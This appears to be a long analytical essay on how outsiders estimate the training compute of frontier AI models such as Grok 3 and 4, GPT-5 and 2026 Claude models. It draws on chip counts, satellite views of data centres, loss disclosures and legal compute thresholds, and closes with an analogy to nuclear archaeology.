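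The chip count is the most certain input. According to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk's xAI unveils Grok-3 with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2025), Colossus opened in September 2024 with 100,000 H100s. xAI then added another 100,000 chips, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that 40 to 95% of them were running by the end of 2024, while Grok 3 was still in training. If xAI used any of the added chips for Grok 3, a count of 100,000 is too low.

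*Some Grok 3 Launch Highlights*, kasperjunge's notes from watching the launch livestream, records that pre-training finished in early January 2025. If the run began when the site opened in early September, it could have lasted about 125 days at most. The notes also mention 122 days, but that is how long xAI took to build the site.

Accounts of the comparison with Grok 2 differ. xAI's written announcement, *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), claims "10x the compute of previous state-of-the-art models" without naming them. SiliconANGLE reported that xAI's researchers said 10 to 15 times Grok 2 on the livestream. R&D World describes the tenfold figure as a comparison between Colossus and xAI's previous supercomputer, and says Musk thought the real value was closer to 15. Epoch AI used a factor of 15.

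Grok 2's compute is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimates it at 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP from xAI's comparisons with GPT-4 and Grok 3, so the Grok 2 and Grok 3 estimates depend on each other, and both depend on the leaked GPT-4 figures. Epoch AI's table gives GPT-4 a 90% interval of 0.8 to 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, much narrower than the entry's "Speculative" label implies. Even if Grok 2 used no more compute than GPT-4, multiplying that interval by fifteen gives 1.2 to 6.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 3.

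### The reported chip-hours

R&D World writes that Grok 3 "reportedly consumed around 200 million GPU-hours". On 100,000 chips that is 2,000 hours, or 83 days, which fits between the opening of the site and early January. The H100's peak speed is 989 trillion FLOP/s in BF16, so at full speed the chips would have performed:

(200 × 10⁶) × 3,600 × (989 × 10¹²) = 7.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Epoch AI's estimate of 4.64 × 10²⁶ FLOP is 65% of this. That is higher than any published utilization rate on Epoch's list and well above the 30 to 50% it considers typical. The next table repeats the calculation for the longest possible run.

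| Chip-hours | Total at 30% utilization (FLOP) | Total at 50% (FLOP) | Utilization needed for 4.64 × 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 million, as reported | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 3.6 × 10²⁶ | 65% |
| 300 million, all 100,000 chips for 125 days | 3.2 × 10²⁶ | 5.3 × 10²⁶ | 43% |

Epoch AI's figure of 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP is therefore possible if the chips worked on Grok 3 almost without a break from the day the site opened. It is also possible if xAI trained in FP8, which doubles the chips' peak speed and so lowers the utilization required over 200 million chip-hours to 33%. But xAI did not give the format in its announcement, and DeepSeek-V3's training, which did use FP8, reached only about 17% of peak FP8 speed. A central estimate of about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP seems at least as well supported.

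Utilization is a guess for most models, including xAI's. In a study of why training compute has grown, Epoch AI had utilization estimates for only 22 models. A separate Epoch AI analysis of research and training compute assumes 15 to 35% for pre-training. Those rates would put Grok 3 at only 1.1 to 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Epoch AI labels the Grok 3 estimate "Confident", but "Likely" would fit better because the utilization, the running time and the comparison with Grok 2 are all uncertain. Still, the factor of 3 that "Confident" allows gives a range of 1.5 × 10²⁶ to 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which includes every total in the table above. The conclusion that Grok 3 was the first model in Epoch AI's dataset above 10²⁶ FLOP also holds, though at 15% utilization the total is only just above that threshold.

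### Grok 4 and reinforcement learning

Epoch AI estimated Grok 4's training compute by scaling up from Grok 3. It assumed 246 million H100-hours, based on what it knew about Grok 3 and on assumptions about how much xAI had added. Epoch warns that xAI's public statements are "often vague" and that the uncertainty is significant. Reaching 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 246 million chip-hours again requires high utilization, 57% of the BF16 peak.

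xAI mostly added reinforcement learning, the stage that follows pre-training. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports that xAI said it used ten times as much compute on this stage for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. That ratio doesn't give an absolute amount, but if the two models had identical pre-training, Epoch AI's totals would imply that reinforcement learning took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Grok 4, or 9% of the total. This estimate depends on the difference between two uncertain totals, so a small change in either could double it or reduce it to zero.

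Chip-hours are also a poor guide to FLOP at this stage, as they were for DeepSeek's R1. In its analysis of research compute, Epoch AI assumes only 5 to 20% utilization for reinforcement learning. If xAI had used another 200 million chip-hours for reinforcement learning, as many as Grok 3 reportedly took in total, its bill for chips would have doubled, but it would have added only 0.4 to 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 8 to 31% of Epoch AI's figure for Grok 3. A legal threshold set in FLOP would therefore reflect little of the extra spending.

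Epoch AI also gives an energy figure, 310 GWh of electricity for training Grok 4. This looks like a physical measurement, but it comes from the same chip-hours:

246 million hours × 0.7 kW per chip × 2.03 for other hardware × 1.2 for cooling and losses × 0.75 average load = 315 GWh

The estimates of cost ($490 million), water and emissions are based on the same number, so they don't corroborate it. A meter reading could have provided an independent check. xAI appears to have powered the site mainly with mobile gas turbines during the run, so records of the fuel burned would show how much energy the whole site used and set an upper limit on the compute. Nobody seems to have published such an estimate for Grok 4.

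### From cooling equipment to chips

Estimating a data centre's capacity is a separate exercise from estimating a training run, and outsiders do it better. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, written for its data on AI data centres, explains that analysts recognise a site by its cooling units, its rows of backup generators and its electrical substation. They count the cooling units and the fans on each one in satellite images, then use manufacturers' specifications to work out how much heat the equipment can remove. Air-quality permits list the generators and any gas turbines, and companies sometimes disclose the power or number of chips. Two divisions then lead from heat to hardware:

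power for computing = cooling capacity ÷ an allowance for other heat sources

number of chips = power for computing ÷ power per chip, including servers and networking

Epoch AI's figures imply about 1,450 W for each installed H100, so 200,000 of them need about 290 MW. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) gives about 300 MW for Colossus in March 2025 and a hardware cost of $7 billion. The close match supports the arithmetic, but both power estimates rely on chip specifications.

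In a test against sites with better-known capacity, Epoch AI found that its power estimates would be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For an estimate of 300 MW, that means a range of 210 to 420 MW, or about 150,000 to 290,000 H100s. The chip type adds more uncertainty, because NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips perform about 1.8 times as many operations per watt as the H100 in 8-bit formats. If an analyst assumed the wrong generation, the compute estimate would be off by nearly that factor.

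Misreading the equipment can cause larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, although each can hold tens of thousands of chips. The best protection is to compare several sources for the same site. For OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six, with figures ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building.

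The method had a public test at Colossus 2, xAI's second Memphis site, after Musk announced in January 2026 that it had reached 1 GW. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reports that an image published by Epoch AI showed only about 350 MW of cooling, enough for perhaps 120,000 to 170,000 Blackwell chips. The advertised design has 550,000. Epoch AI's own model estimated that the site had 110,000.

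SpaceX's later disclosures support the outside reading. Its stock-market filing of May 2026 states that Colossus 1 and 2 "collectively provide approximately 1.0 gigawatt", and a company presentation gives the same total for the end of March, two months after Musk claimed that figure for one site alone. Outside estimates of AI hardware can rarely be checked against a company's formal disclosures, and in this case the estimate was closer than Musk's claim.

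### What the building does not show

A site's power limits how many chips can run, and the number of chips limits how large a training run can be, but neither figure is evidence of how the chips were used. Between the completion of Colossus's second phase in February 2025 and Grok 4's release in July, 200,000 chips could have supplied roughly 750 million chip-hours, three times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. The remainder could have gone to experiments, other models or answering users' questions, or some of the chips could have been idle.

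A training run can use far fewer chips than its developer has. In late 2024 Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s that it said would train leading models, but Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest training run it disclosed in 2025, used 32,000. An analyst who assumed that the run used the whole cluster would have overstated the number of chips about threefold.

A data centre can also be finished before it has its chips. When SemiAnalysis described the construction of Colossus 2, it expected the building to be ready while xAI still had to raise the money for the chips. Satellite images of the finished cooling equipment would have looked much the same with or without the chips.

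Even a data centre's user can change without any visible sign. In May 2026 Anthropic, a competitor of xAI, agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month, according to Epoch AI's documentation. Google signed a deal for 110,000 chips from October 2026. An analyst watching only the cooling towers would have kept attributing that capacity to Grok. At many other sites the user was never public. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that site's computing power at 237 MW, but marks the user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative".

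The main difference from a reactor is that a data centre's owner can switch its computation from one model to another by changing the software. A reactor's heat fixes roughly how much plutonium it can make, even if its operators divert some of the neutrons to tritium. A data centre's electricity use can similarly be converted into total computation, and Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4 work out to 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP per megawatt-hour. But a particular model's share of that total can be anything from zero to all of it.

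### Counting clusters and counting chips

Colossus is better documented than most AI supercomputers. Pilz and colleagues searched company announcements, lists of supercomputers and Epoch AI's model database for AI supercomputers that started up between 2019 and early 2025 and had at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time. They found about 500, which they estimate made up 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. They found about half of the systems used for the 25 largest training runs. Coverage was uneven because Google says little about where it deploys the chips it designs, and Chinese data were limited.

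Epoch AI's newer collection, which uses satellite images and concentrates on large sites opened since 2024, covers an estimated 46% of the world's installed AI compute (90% interval 30–79%). Much of this uncertainty is about the world total, because both projects measure their coverage against estimates of how many AI chips manufacturers have produced or sold.

Those sales estimates are the nearest equivalent to a national stockpile figure. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* describes how Epoch AI combined financial reports with analysts' estimates for NVIDIA, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. The total, published in January 2026, was over 15 million H100-equivalents, drawing more than 10 GW. An H100-equivalent is the amount of hardware that matches one H100's peak speed in 8-bit formats. Counting sales also covers data centres that nobody has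 located, as counting North Korea's centrifuge purchases covers hidden plants. But a chip that has been sold may not be running, because it is in a warehouse or waiting for power. Epoch AI estimates that only about 70% of the chips Google owned at the end of 2025 were running.

In September 2026 Epoch AI went a step further and estimated how much of this hardware each leading developer could use.

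| Developer, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Top of interval ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,740,000 | 1,250,000–2,190,000 | 1.8 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,580,000 | 1,010,000–2,550,000 | 2.5 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,720,000 | 2.0 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,640,000 | 2.7 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 635,000 | 587,000–787,000 | 1.3 |

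SpaceXAI's range is the narrowest because nearly all of its chips were in two known buildings. For Google and Meta, Epoch AI had to guess how much of each company's hardware went to its AI laboratory rather than to advertising, search or cloud customers. The estimates in the table add up to about 6.1 million chips, some 40% of those sold, so most of the world's AI hardware probably served other purposes.

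Like the estimate of DeepSeek's fleet, these figures give an upper limit on the compute a developer could have used for training, but little information about any single run, which often uses far less. At 20% of their FP8 peak, roughly what DeepSeek-V3 achieved, OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have matched Grok 4's entire estimated training compute in about eight days.

### Colossus 2 and the Grok models of 2026

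By mid-2026 the two Colossus sites held about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, of which Epoch AI thinks around 1.1 million remained available to SpaceXAI. The first 110,000 chips at Colossus 2, running since October 2025, could have matched Grok 4's estimated compute in about 53 days at the same 20% utilisation. SpaceXAI could therefore have trained much larger models than Grok 4 in 2026.

There is no good public evidence that a later Grok model used more training compute than Grok 4. In July 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, and no 2026 Grok model appears to have a published compute estimate. Musk announced in a post reproduced by Backlist that V9-Medium, a Grok model with 1.5 trillion parameters, had finished training and would begin reinforcement learning within days. For Grok 5, R&D World reports rumours of 6 trillion parameters and more than 200,000 chips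 at Colossus 2. Estimating compute by counting operations would also require the number of parameters active for each token and the number of tokens, and the hardware method would require the length of time the chips ran.

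## GPT-5 and the 2026 Claude models: less compute than expected

Some of the strongest models from OpenAI and Anthropic apparently took less training compute than forecasters expected. Forecasters had expected leading models to grow in a similar way to Grok 4, which took about 24 times the compute usually estimated for GPT-4. Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. In December 2026 Anthropic said that most of the Claude models it had released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP each. Neither company has published a total for any of these models, so outsiders can be much more confident that their forecasts were too high than about how far off they were.

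### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Before GPT-5, OpenAI used roughly 100 times more compute for each whole-numbered generation of GPT than for the previous one. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that another such increase would have taken GPT-5's pre-training to 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI had found a way to improve its models with less compute.

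Most language models used to take about 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers developed the reinforcement learning techniques behind reasoning models. After that, tripling post-training compute improved a model at least as much as tripling pre-training compute, and when post-training was 1% of the total, tripling it added only about 2%. Epoch AI estimates that the new techniques let a developer cut pre-training compute about tenfold and still get the same performance. Its illustrative round figures are $200 million for pre-training and $2 million for post-training for GPT-4.5, compared with $20 million and $2 million for an equally good model trained with the new techniques.

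OpenAI could also have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time. Experiments on a large model are slow and expensive, good post-training data takes time to collect, and Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. The explanation is plausible, but it is an argument about incentives and includes no evidence about the chips or tokens that OpenAI used for GPT-5.

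The article gives no FLOP figure for GPT-5, but its reasoning implies a range of about 2 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶. The upper end is GPT-4.5's pre-training compute, which tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* puts at ten times GPT-4's. The lower end, only slightly more than GPT-4's compute, assumes OpenAI took the whole tenfold saving. Both ends depend on the leaked GPT-4 figures. The tenfold saving is also rough, because Epoch AI estimated it from limited data and it varies by benchmark.

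Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, including experiments, since the company's spending on research compute was on track to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to reverse the decline in training compute and probably exceed GPT-4.5. By one estimate it cites, developers could scale up post-training compute tenfold every four months. If post-training started at 1% of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training after eight months, and tripling it again would double total training compute. By then, developers could no longer scale up post-training without a large increase in total compute, and OpenAI would have many more chips for larger runs. Epoch AI said the main things that could prevent this were shortages of good pre-training data and of environments for reinforcement learning.

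### What OpenAI's loss figures added

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pre-training loss of the company's models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra. Pre-training loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token of text it has not seen. More compute and better training methods both lower it.

The figures support Epoch AI's ranking of GPT-5 below GPT-4.5 in training compute. According to the newsletter writer thezvi, the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, except in GPT-4.5. If OpenAI had given GPT-5 as much pre-training compute as GPT-4.5, with methods at least as good, GPT-5's loss should have been at least as low. This inference is uncertain because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, it says that its test text is small, and the researcher Toby Ord suspects that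 the measurement produced the shape of the curve.

Epoch AI's forecast for GPT-6 is plausible but harder to confirm. The loss fell from 0.876 for GPT-4.5 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, which is consistent with the forecast. But better methods could explain some or all of that fall, and OpenAI does not appear to have published the compute for any GPT-6 model.

### Anthropic's ceiling

Anthropic answered on 4 December. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, published the company's loss figures, and Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and its chief architect, posted a statement about compute. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese AI outlet 机器之心, reports that McCandlish said people often overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, had taken less than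 10²⁶ FLOP, and many had taken far less. Kaplan added that a developer could stay at the frontier in future without any single run above 10²⁶ FLOP.

This is a loose ceiling, since a model that took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and one that took 9 × 10²⁵ would both fit under it. The word "most" also leaves room for exceptions. Anthropic sells models in several sizes, with Haiku the smallest, followed by Sonnet, Opus and Fable, so it could truthfully say "most" even if its largest models were well above the line. The most likely exceptions are Fable and Mythos, a related model that Anthropic first offered to a small group. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reports that leaked drafts described Mythos as larger than any Opus model and very expensive to run.

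There may also be fewer training runs than models. *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs* asked Claude and GPT models multiple-choice questions about dated news events to find where their knowledge ends. It concludes, speculatively, that every Claude model from Opus 4.7 onwards came from one pre-training run with data up to late December 2025. If so, a statement about many models may describe only a few runs.

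Anthropic did not explain its accounting in detail. McCandlish later clarified that the total includes reinforcement learning, but it is still unclear how he treated distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. If Anthropic trained a large model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and used it to teach an Opus model that took 7 × 10²⁵, the total for Opus would be 3.7 × 10²⁶ with the larger model's training included and under 10²⁶ without it. Epoch AI had raised the same question about synthetic data in its GPT-5 article and left it open.

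No outsider has audited the statement, and Anthropic benefits from it. The company has argued since June 2026 that the legal compute threshold for large developers should fall to 10²⁵ FLOP, and the disclosure helps that case by showing that strong models can stay under the existing one. A low figure also makes its engineers look efficient. But the lower threshold would cover more of Anthropic's own models, so the company is not simply trying to escape regulation. It had also recently listed its shares, and thezvi points out that a newly listed company can face legal challenges over the numbers it publishes, so a plain falsehood would be risky. Anthropic could still safely flatter itself with a true but loosely worded statement, and the words "most" and "many" are vague enough to allow that.

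The claim is at least consistent with what outsiders know of Anthropic's hardware. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had an estimated 1.19 million H100-equivalents, which could have performed 10²⁶ FLOP in about two and a half days at 20% of their FP8 peak. Kaplan said that compute remains perhaps the most important resource for AI research because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it, so a company could easily have a large fleet and still use modest compute for each training run.

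### The estimates before the disclosure

Not every outside estimate was too high. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, like most of the best models since GPT-4, used less than three times GPT-4's compute, or under about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Anthropic's disclosure does not cover Claude 3.7 Sonnet because the model dates from 2025, but the estimate fits the pattern Anthropic described.

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, had guessed much higher, putting the Opus 4 series at 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. He explained what he then changed in a reply on the forum page *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), which shows how such a guess is made.

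He reasoned backwards from Anthropic's business. The price of the model's output and the company's profit margin give the cost of producing a token. The cost and the speed of the chips give the amount of work per token, and that gives the number of active parameters. This last step needs an assumption about how much of the chips' speed the model uses when it answers. Nesov had assumed 60 to 70%, which led him to about 650 billion active parameters. He also assumed that Anthropic trained on 120 tokens for each of them, or 78 trillion in all. The usual operation count reproduces his figure:

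6 × (650 × 10⁹) × (78 × 10¹²) = 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP

After the disclosure he lowered the utilization to perhaps 40% and the ratio to 60 tokens per parameter. A lower utilization means that the same cost pays for less work, so the model has to be smaller, at about 450 billion active parameters:

6 × (450 × 10⁹) × (27 × 10¹²) = 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Nesov sets the number of tokens in proportion to the number of parameters, so the compute estimate scales with the square of the parameter count. Cutting the parameter count by a factor of 1.4 halves the estimate, and halving the ratio of tokens to parameters halves it again.

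His estimate of the number of operations fell fourfold, but his estimate of the hardware fell only by half, from 50,000 to 25,000 H100s, because he also changed the number format from FP8 to BF16, in which an H100 is half as fast.

His other guesses have moved by about the same factor:

| Model | Nesov's guess before (FLOP) | After (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 series | 3 × 10²⁶ | about 7 × 10²⁵ |
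| Mythos 5 or Fable 5 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | about 3 × 10²⁶ |
| Anthropic's next large model, due to start training in January 2027 | 6 × 10²⁷ | about 1.5 × 10²⁷ |

*Model size scaling in 2023-2031* gives the figure of 1.3 × 10²⁷, which Nesov attached to "probably Mythos 5". The later figure of 3 × 10²⁶ is a supposition about Fable 5. A few mistaken inputs affected every number based on them, as did the 250 MWt that analysts once assumed for China's reactors.

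The new figures are no better tested than the old ones. Nesov knew the answer had to be below 10²⁶ for some of the Opus models, and he adjusted three assumptions until it was. Other adjustments would have fitted equally well, such as an even lower utilization with the old ratio of tokens to parameters. He can infer from the disclosure that the product of his earlier assumptions was too high, but not which assumption was wrong. He still expects Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5, to be above 10²⁶.

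### Why benchmarks and trends run high

Nesov at least tried to estimate the model's size. Two quicker ways of guessing, from benchmark scores and from past growth, assume that the relation between compute and capability stays the same, but it has been changing quickly.

The benchmark method overstates the compute of any model that is more efficient than the reference group. Reinforcement learning has made this problem worse, as is evident in OpenAI's models. 机器之心 reports both the loss figures below, which are OpenAI's, and the capability scores, which come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combination of many benchmarks.

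| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Epoch AI estimates that o3 took less than three times GPT-4's compute, while GPT-4.5's pre-training alone took about ten times GPT-4's. Inferring compute from scores alone would get both the amounts and the order wrong, placing o3 above GPT-4.5. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Kaplan found the same pattern in Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, whose losses were almost identical while their scores rose from 130 to 140.

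Capability growth sped up just as compute growth slowed for the best models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over two years as in the two years before. The change came around April 2024, when developers were turning to reinforcement learning. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places models and benchmarks on one numerical scale without assuming anything about training compute, so researchers can compare capability with compute where compute is known, instead of deriving one from the other.

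Extrapolating past growth has the same problem. The compute of the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, which comes to a factor of 56 over the two and a half years after GPT-4. The largest known run, Grok 4, used 24 times GPT-4's compute. Most of the best-performing models used less than 3 times GPT-4's compute, because the models trained with the most compute were often not the best. Epoch AI cites Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth as an example, since it did not clearly beat its rivals on benchmarks.

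*My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60 to 80% of AI progress to better algorithms. If that share applies to growth measured on a logarithmic scale, a tenfold gain in effective compute combines a four- to sixfold gain from algorithms with only a 1.6- to 2.5-fold increase in actual operations. Crediting the whole gain to compute would then overestimate the increase in operations by a factor of roughly four to six, about the size of Nesov's revision. The match is weak evidence because the 60 to 80% share is a guess.

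Growth in spending can also mislead. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used investment and the way developers divide their compute among models to project 10 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Such projections can go wrong if developers put a growing share of their budgets into experiments and synthetic data, as Kaplan describes. It is still unknown whether Epoch's figure of 10 was too high, because the companies most likely to have exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP do not publish their compute totals.

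### The legal lines at 10²⁵ and 10²⁶

Legislators adopted training compute as a test because a developer can calculate it before a model is finished, when nobody can yet measure what the model does. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends it only as a first filter for deciding which models regulators should examine more closely. It also recommends that regulators update the thresholds and combine them with other measures.

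The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, a category that includes models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, as does New York's RAISE Act. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as another state with a frontier AI law.

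National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that California treats anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations as a "frontier developer", who must report serious safety incidents to the state. A frontier developer with revenue above $500 million a year must also publish a safety framework and send the state regular risk assessments. These duties fall on the company, so one Mythos or Fable model above that threshold would be enough to cover Anthropic. But the duty to publish a transparency report before release applies to each frontier model, so an Opus model at 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP would not need one, however capable it was.

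An outside estimate can easily fall on the wrong side. The next table is based on Nesov's two figures for the Opus 4 series, with the error modeled as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and a 90% interval of either a factor of 3 or a factor of 10 in each direction.

| Central estimate (FLOP) | Interval | Chance of exceeding 10²⁵ | Chance of exceeding 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²⁶ | factor of 3 | over 99% | 95% |
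| 3 × 10²⁶ | factor of 10 | 99% | 78% |
| 7.3 × 10²⁵ | factor of 3 | over 99% | 32% |
| 7.3 × 10²⁵ | factor of 10 | 92% | 41% |

Both figures are far enough above the European threshold that a threefold error would not matter, and the model would still exceed it even if the higher figure were a tenfold overestimate. At the American threshold, a threefold overestimate would make a model trained with 10²⁶ operations appear to have used 3 × 10²⁶, so it would look clearly covered when it is on the boundary. Number format also matters because California counts integer and floating-point operations regardless of precision, so a developer training in FP8 can reach the threshold in half the chip-time needed with BF16.

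Errors in outside estimates do not change anyone's legal duties, because each developer applies the test to its own records, but they do limit who could notice if a developer got it wrong. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out that the California and New York laws impose duties only on model developers. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that never became law, would also have covered the companies that supply computing power, whose records could have served as a second source.

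California cannot easily change its compute threshold. According to a California State Assembly analysis of SB 53, legislators narrowed the bill to exclude models below the threshold, raised the revenue test from $100 million and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust definitions by regulation. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) states that models behind the frontier may eventually pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. The Governor of California (2025) said the law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year.

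A broader review came on 18 November 2026, sooner than the law might suggest. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) set out proposals from a group of experts, including baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and state power to order an emergency shutdown. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists a further recommendation that developers disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development. Under the plan as described in Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, the state could also cap that amount. None of this is law yet, and the legislature was due to return on 7 December.

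The proposed cap would limit the share of a company's fleet that runs AI systems doing research, rather than training compute. This share leaves even less trace outside the company than the length of a training run. Estimates from cooling equipment or chip sales could bound the size of the whole fleet but would not show how much of it is used this way, so enforcement would depend on the developer's logs.

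Lower compute needs also affect proposals for international agreements that monitor large clusters. On the LessWrong page, backslashN argued that Anthropic's statement is bad news for such agreements, because unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough to train dangerous models. Nesov replied that this depends on where the dangerous capabilities begin. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and methods introduced since then cut the compute needed by a factor of three, reproducing it would still take about 10²⁶ FLOP. His reply assumes that methods will stop improving at that point, which is hard to reconcile with the trend he describes.

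### What developers disclose

Developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, generally disclose less than they used to. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documents for 41 such releases from 17 model families against 24 criteria for disclosure about pre-training. Only two met the criterion for the compute of the final training run. Some others gave chip-hours but did not adequately explain how the developer had counted them.

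Islam and Zaman also compared each release with the previous one in the same family. Disclosure fell in 11 of 24 comparisons, rose in six and stayed level in seven. The compute criteria had ten losses and six gains. DeepSeek met 6 of the 24 criteria in each of its first three entries, then 5, 4 and 3 in the next three. OLMo 3, from a family that publishes its training code and data, met as many criteria as OLMo 2 but no longer met the one for final training compute. A language model did the first round of coding, and both researchers then checked every entry. A release that relies on an earlier report without citing it gets no credit for that report, so some of the decline may reflect careless documentation more than secrecy.

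The audit leaves out closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude, but companies have started to publish loss figures for such models. After OpenAI released its figures, Microsoft reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model, close to that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's figures fall from 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023 to 0.237 for Fable 5.2. They can't be compared with OpenAI's because the two companies use different test texts and split text into tokens differently. Microsoft's figure is comparable with OpenAI's only because OpenAI let Microsoft use the same test and the two companies share a tokenizer.

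Loss gives outsiders a new way to estimate compute. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning, which avoids one weakness of benchmark scores, but a lower loss can come from either more compute or better methods. 机器之心 cites an analysis by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026, with no comparable acceleration in capability scores. Nesov thinks the low loss of Opus 5.5 reflects new training methods that have about the same effect as tripling compute. An analyst who did not know about those methods could attribute the same loss to a training run three times larger.

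## Checking an estimate afterwards: reactor graphite, uranium tails and training logs

Someone who guesses a model's training compute from its loss will probably never find out whether the guess was right. Producing plutonium or HEU, however, changes the materials in and around the plant, and some of the changes last for thousands of years, so inspectors with access could, at least in principle, test a declaration or an outside estimate decades later. Chips keep no such trace of their calculations, so anyone checking a training run has to look at records, and the developer holds most of them.

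### Neutrons and graphite

In *Nuclear Archaeology* (1993), Steve Fetter of the University of Maryland proposed ways to check a country's past production of fissile material from physical evidence. He wanted a test that did not depend on paperwork, because people who knew a plant well could invent a self-consistent false operating history, and recent records would be in computer files that anyone could alter without leaving a trace.

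A few of the neutrons in a production reactor hit the permanent parts of the core. Graphite contains traces of calcium, and when an atom of calcium-40 absorbs a neutron it becomes calcium-41. This isotope hardly exists in nature and has a half-life of about 100,000 years, so nearly all of it stays in the graphite. For the exposures that matter here, the relation is simple:

calcium-41 ÷ calcium-40 ≈ σ × Φ

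Here Φ is the fluence, the number of neutrons that have crossed each square centimetre, and σ is the chance of absorption, expressed as an area (0.41 × 10⁻²⁴ cm² for calcium-40). At the neutron flux Fetter gives for graphite reactors, 40 years at half capacity would produce a fluence of about 6.3 × 10²¹ neutrons per square centimetre, enough to convert one calcium-40 atom in about 390. The fluence in a reactor that had burned a single load of fuel would be roughly a hundred times lower, but laboratory instruments could still detect it.

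Because the result is a ratio, it doesn't depend on how much calcium the graphite contained, which ranged from 0.13 to 210 parts per million in samples of Hanford's graphite. Fetter started with 67 radioactive isotopes that are absent from nature and last more than a century. Ten met all his other conditions, and calcium-41 and nickel-59 suited graphite best. Carbon-14 is unsuitable because 8 parts per million of nitrogen in the graphite produce as much of it as the carbon does.

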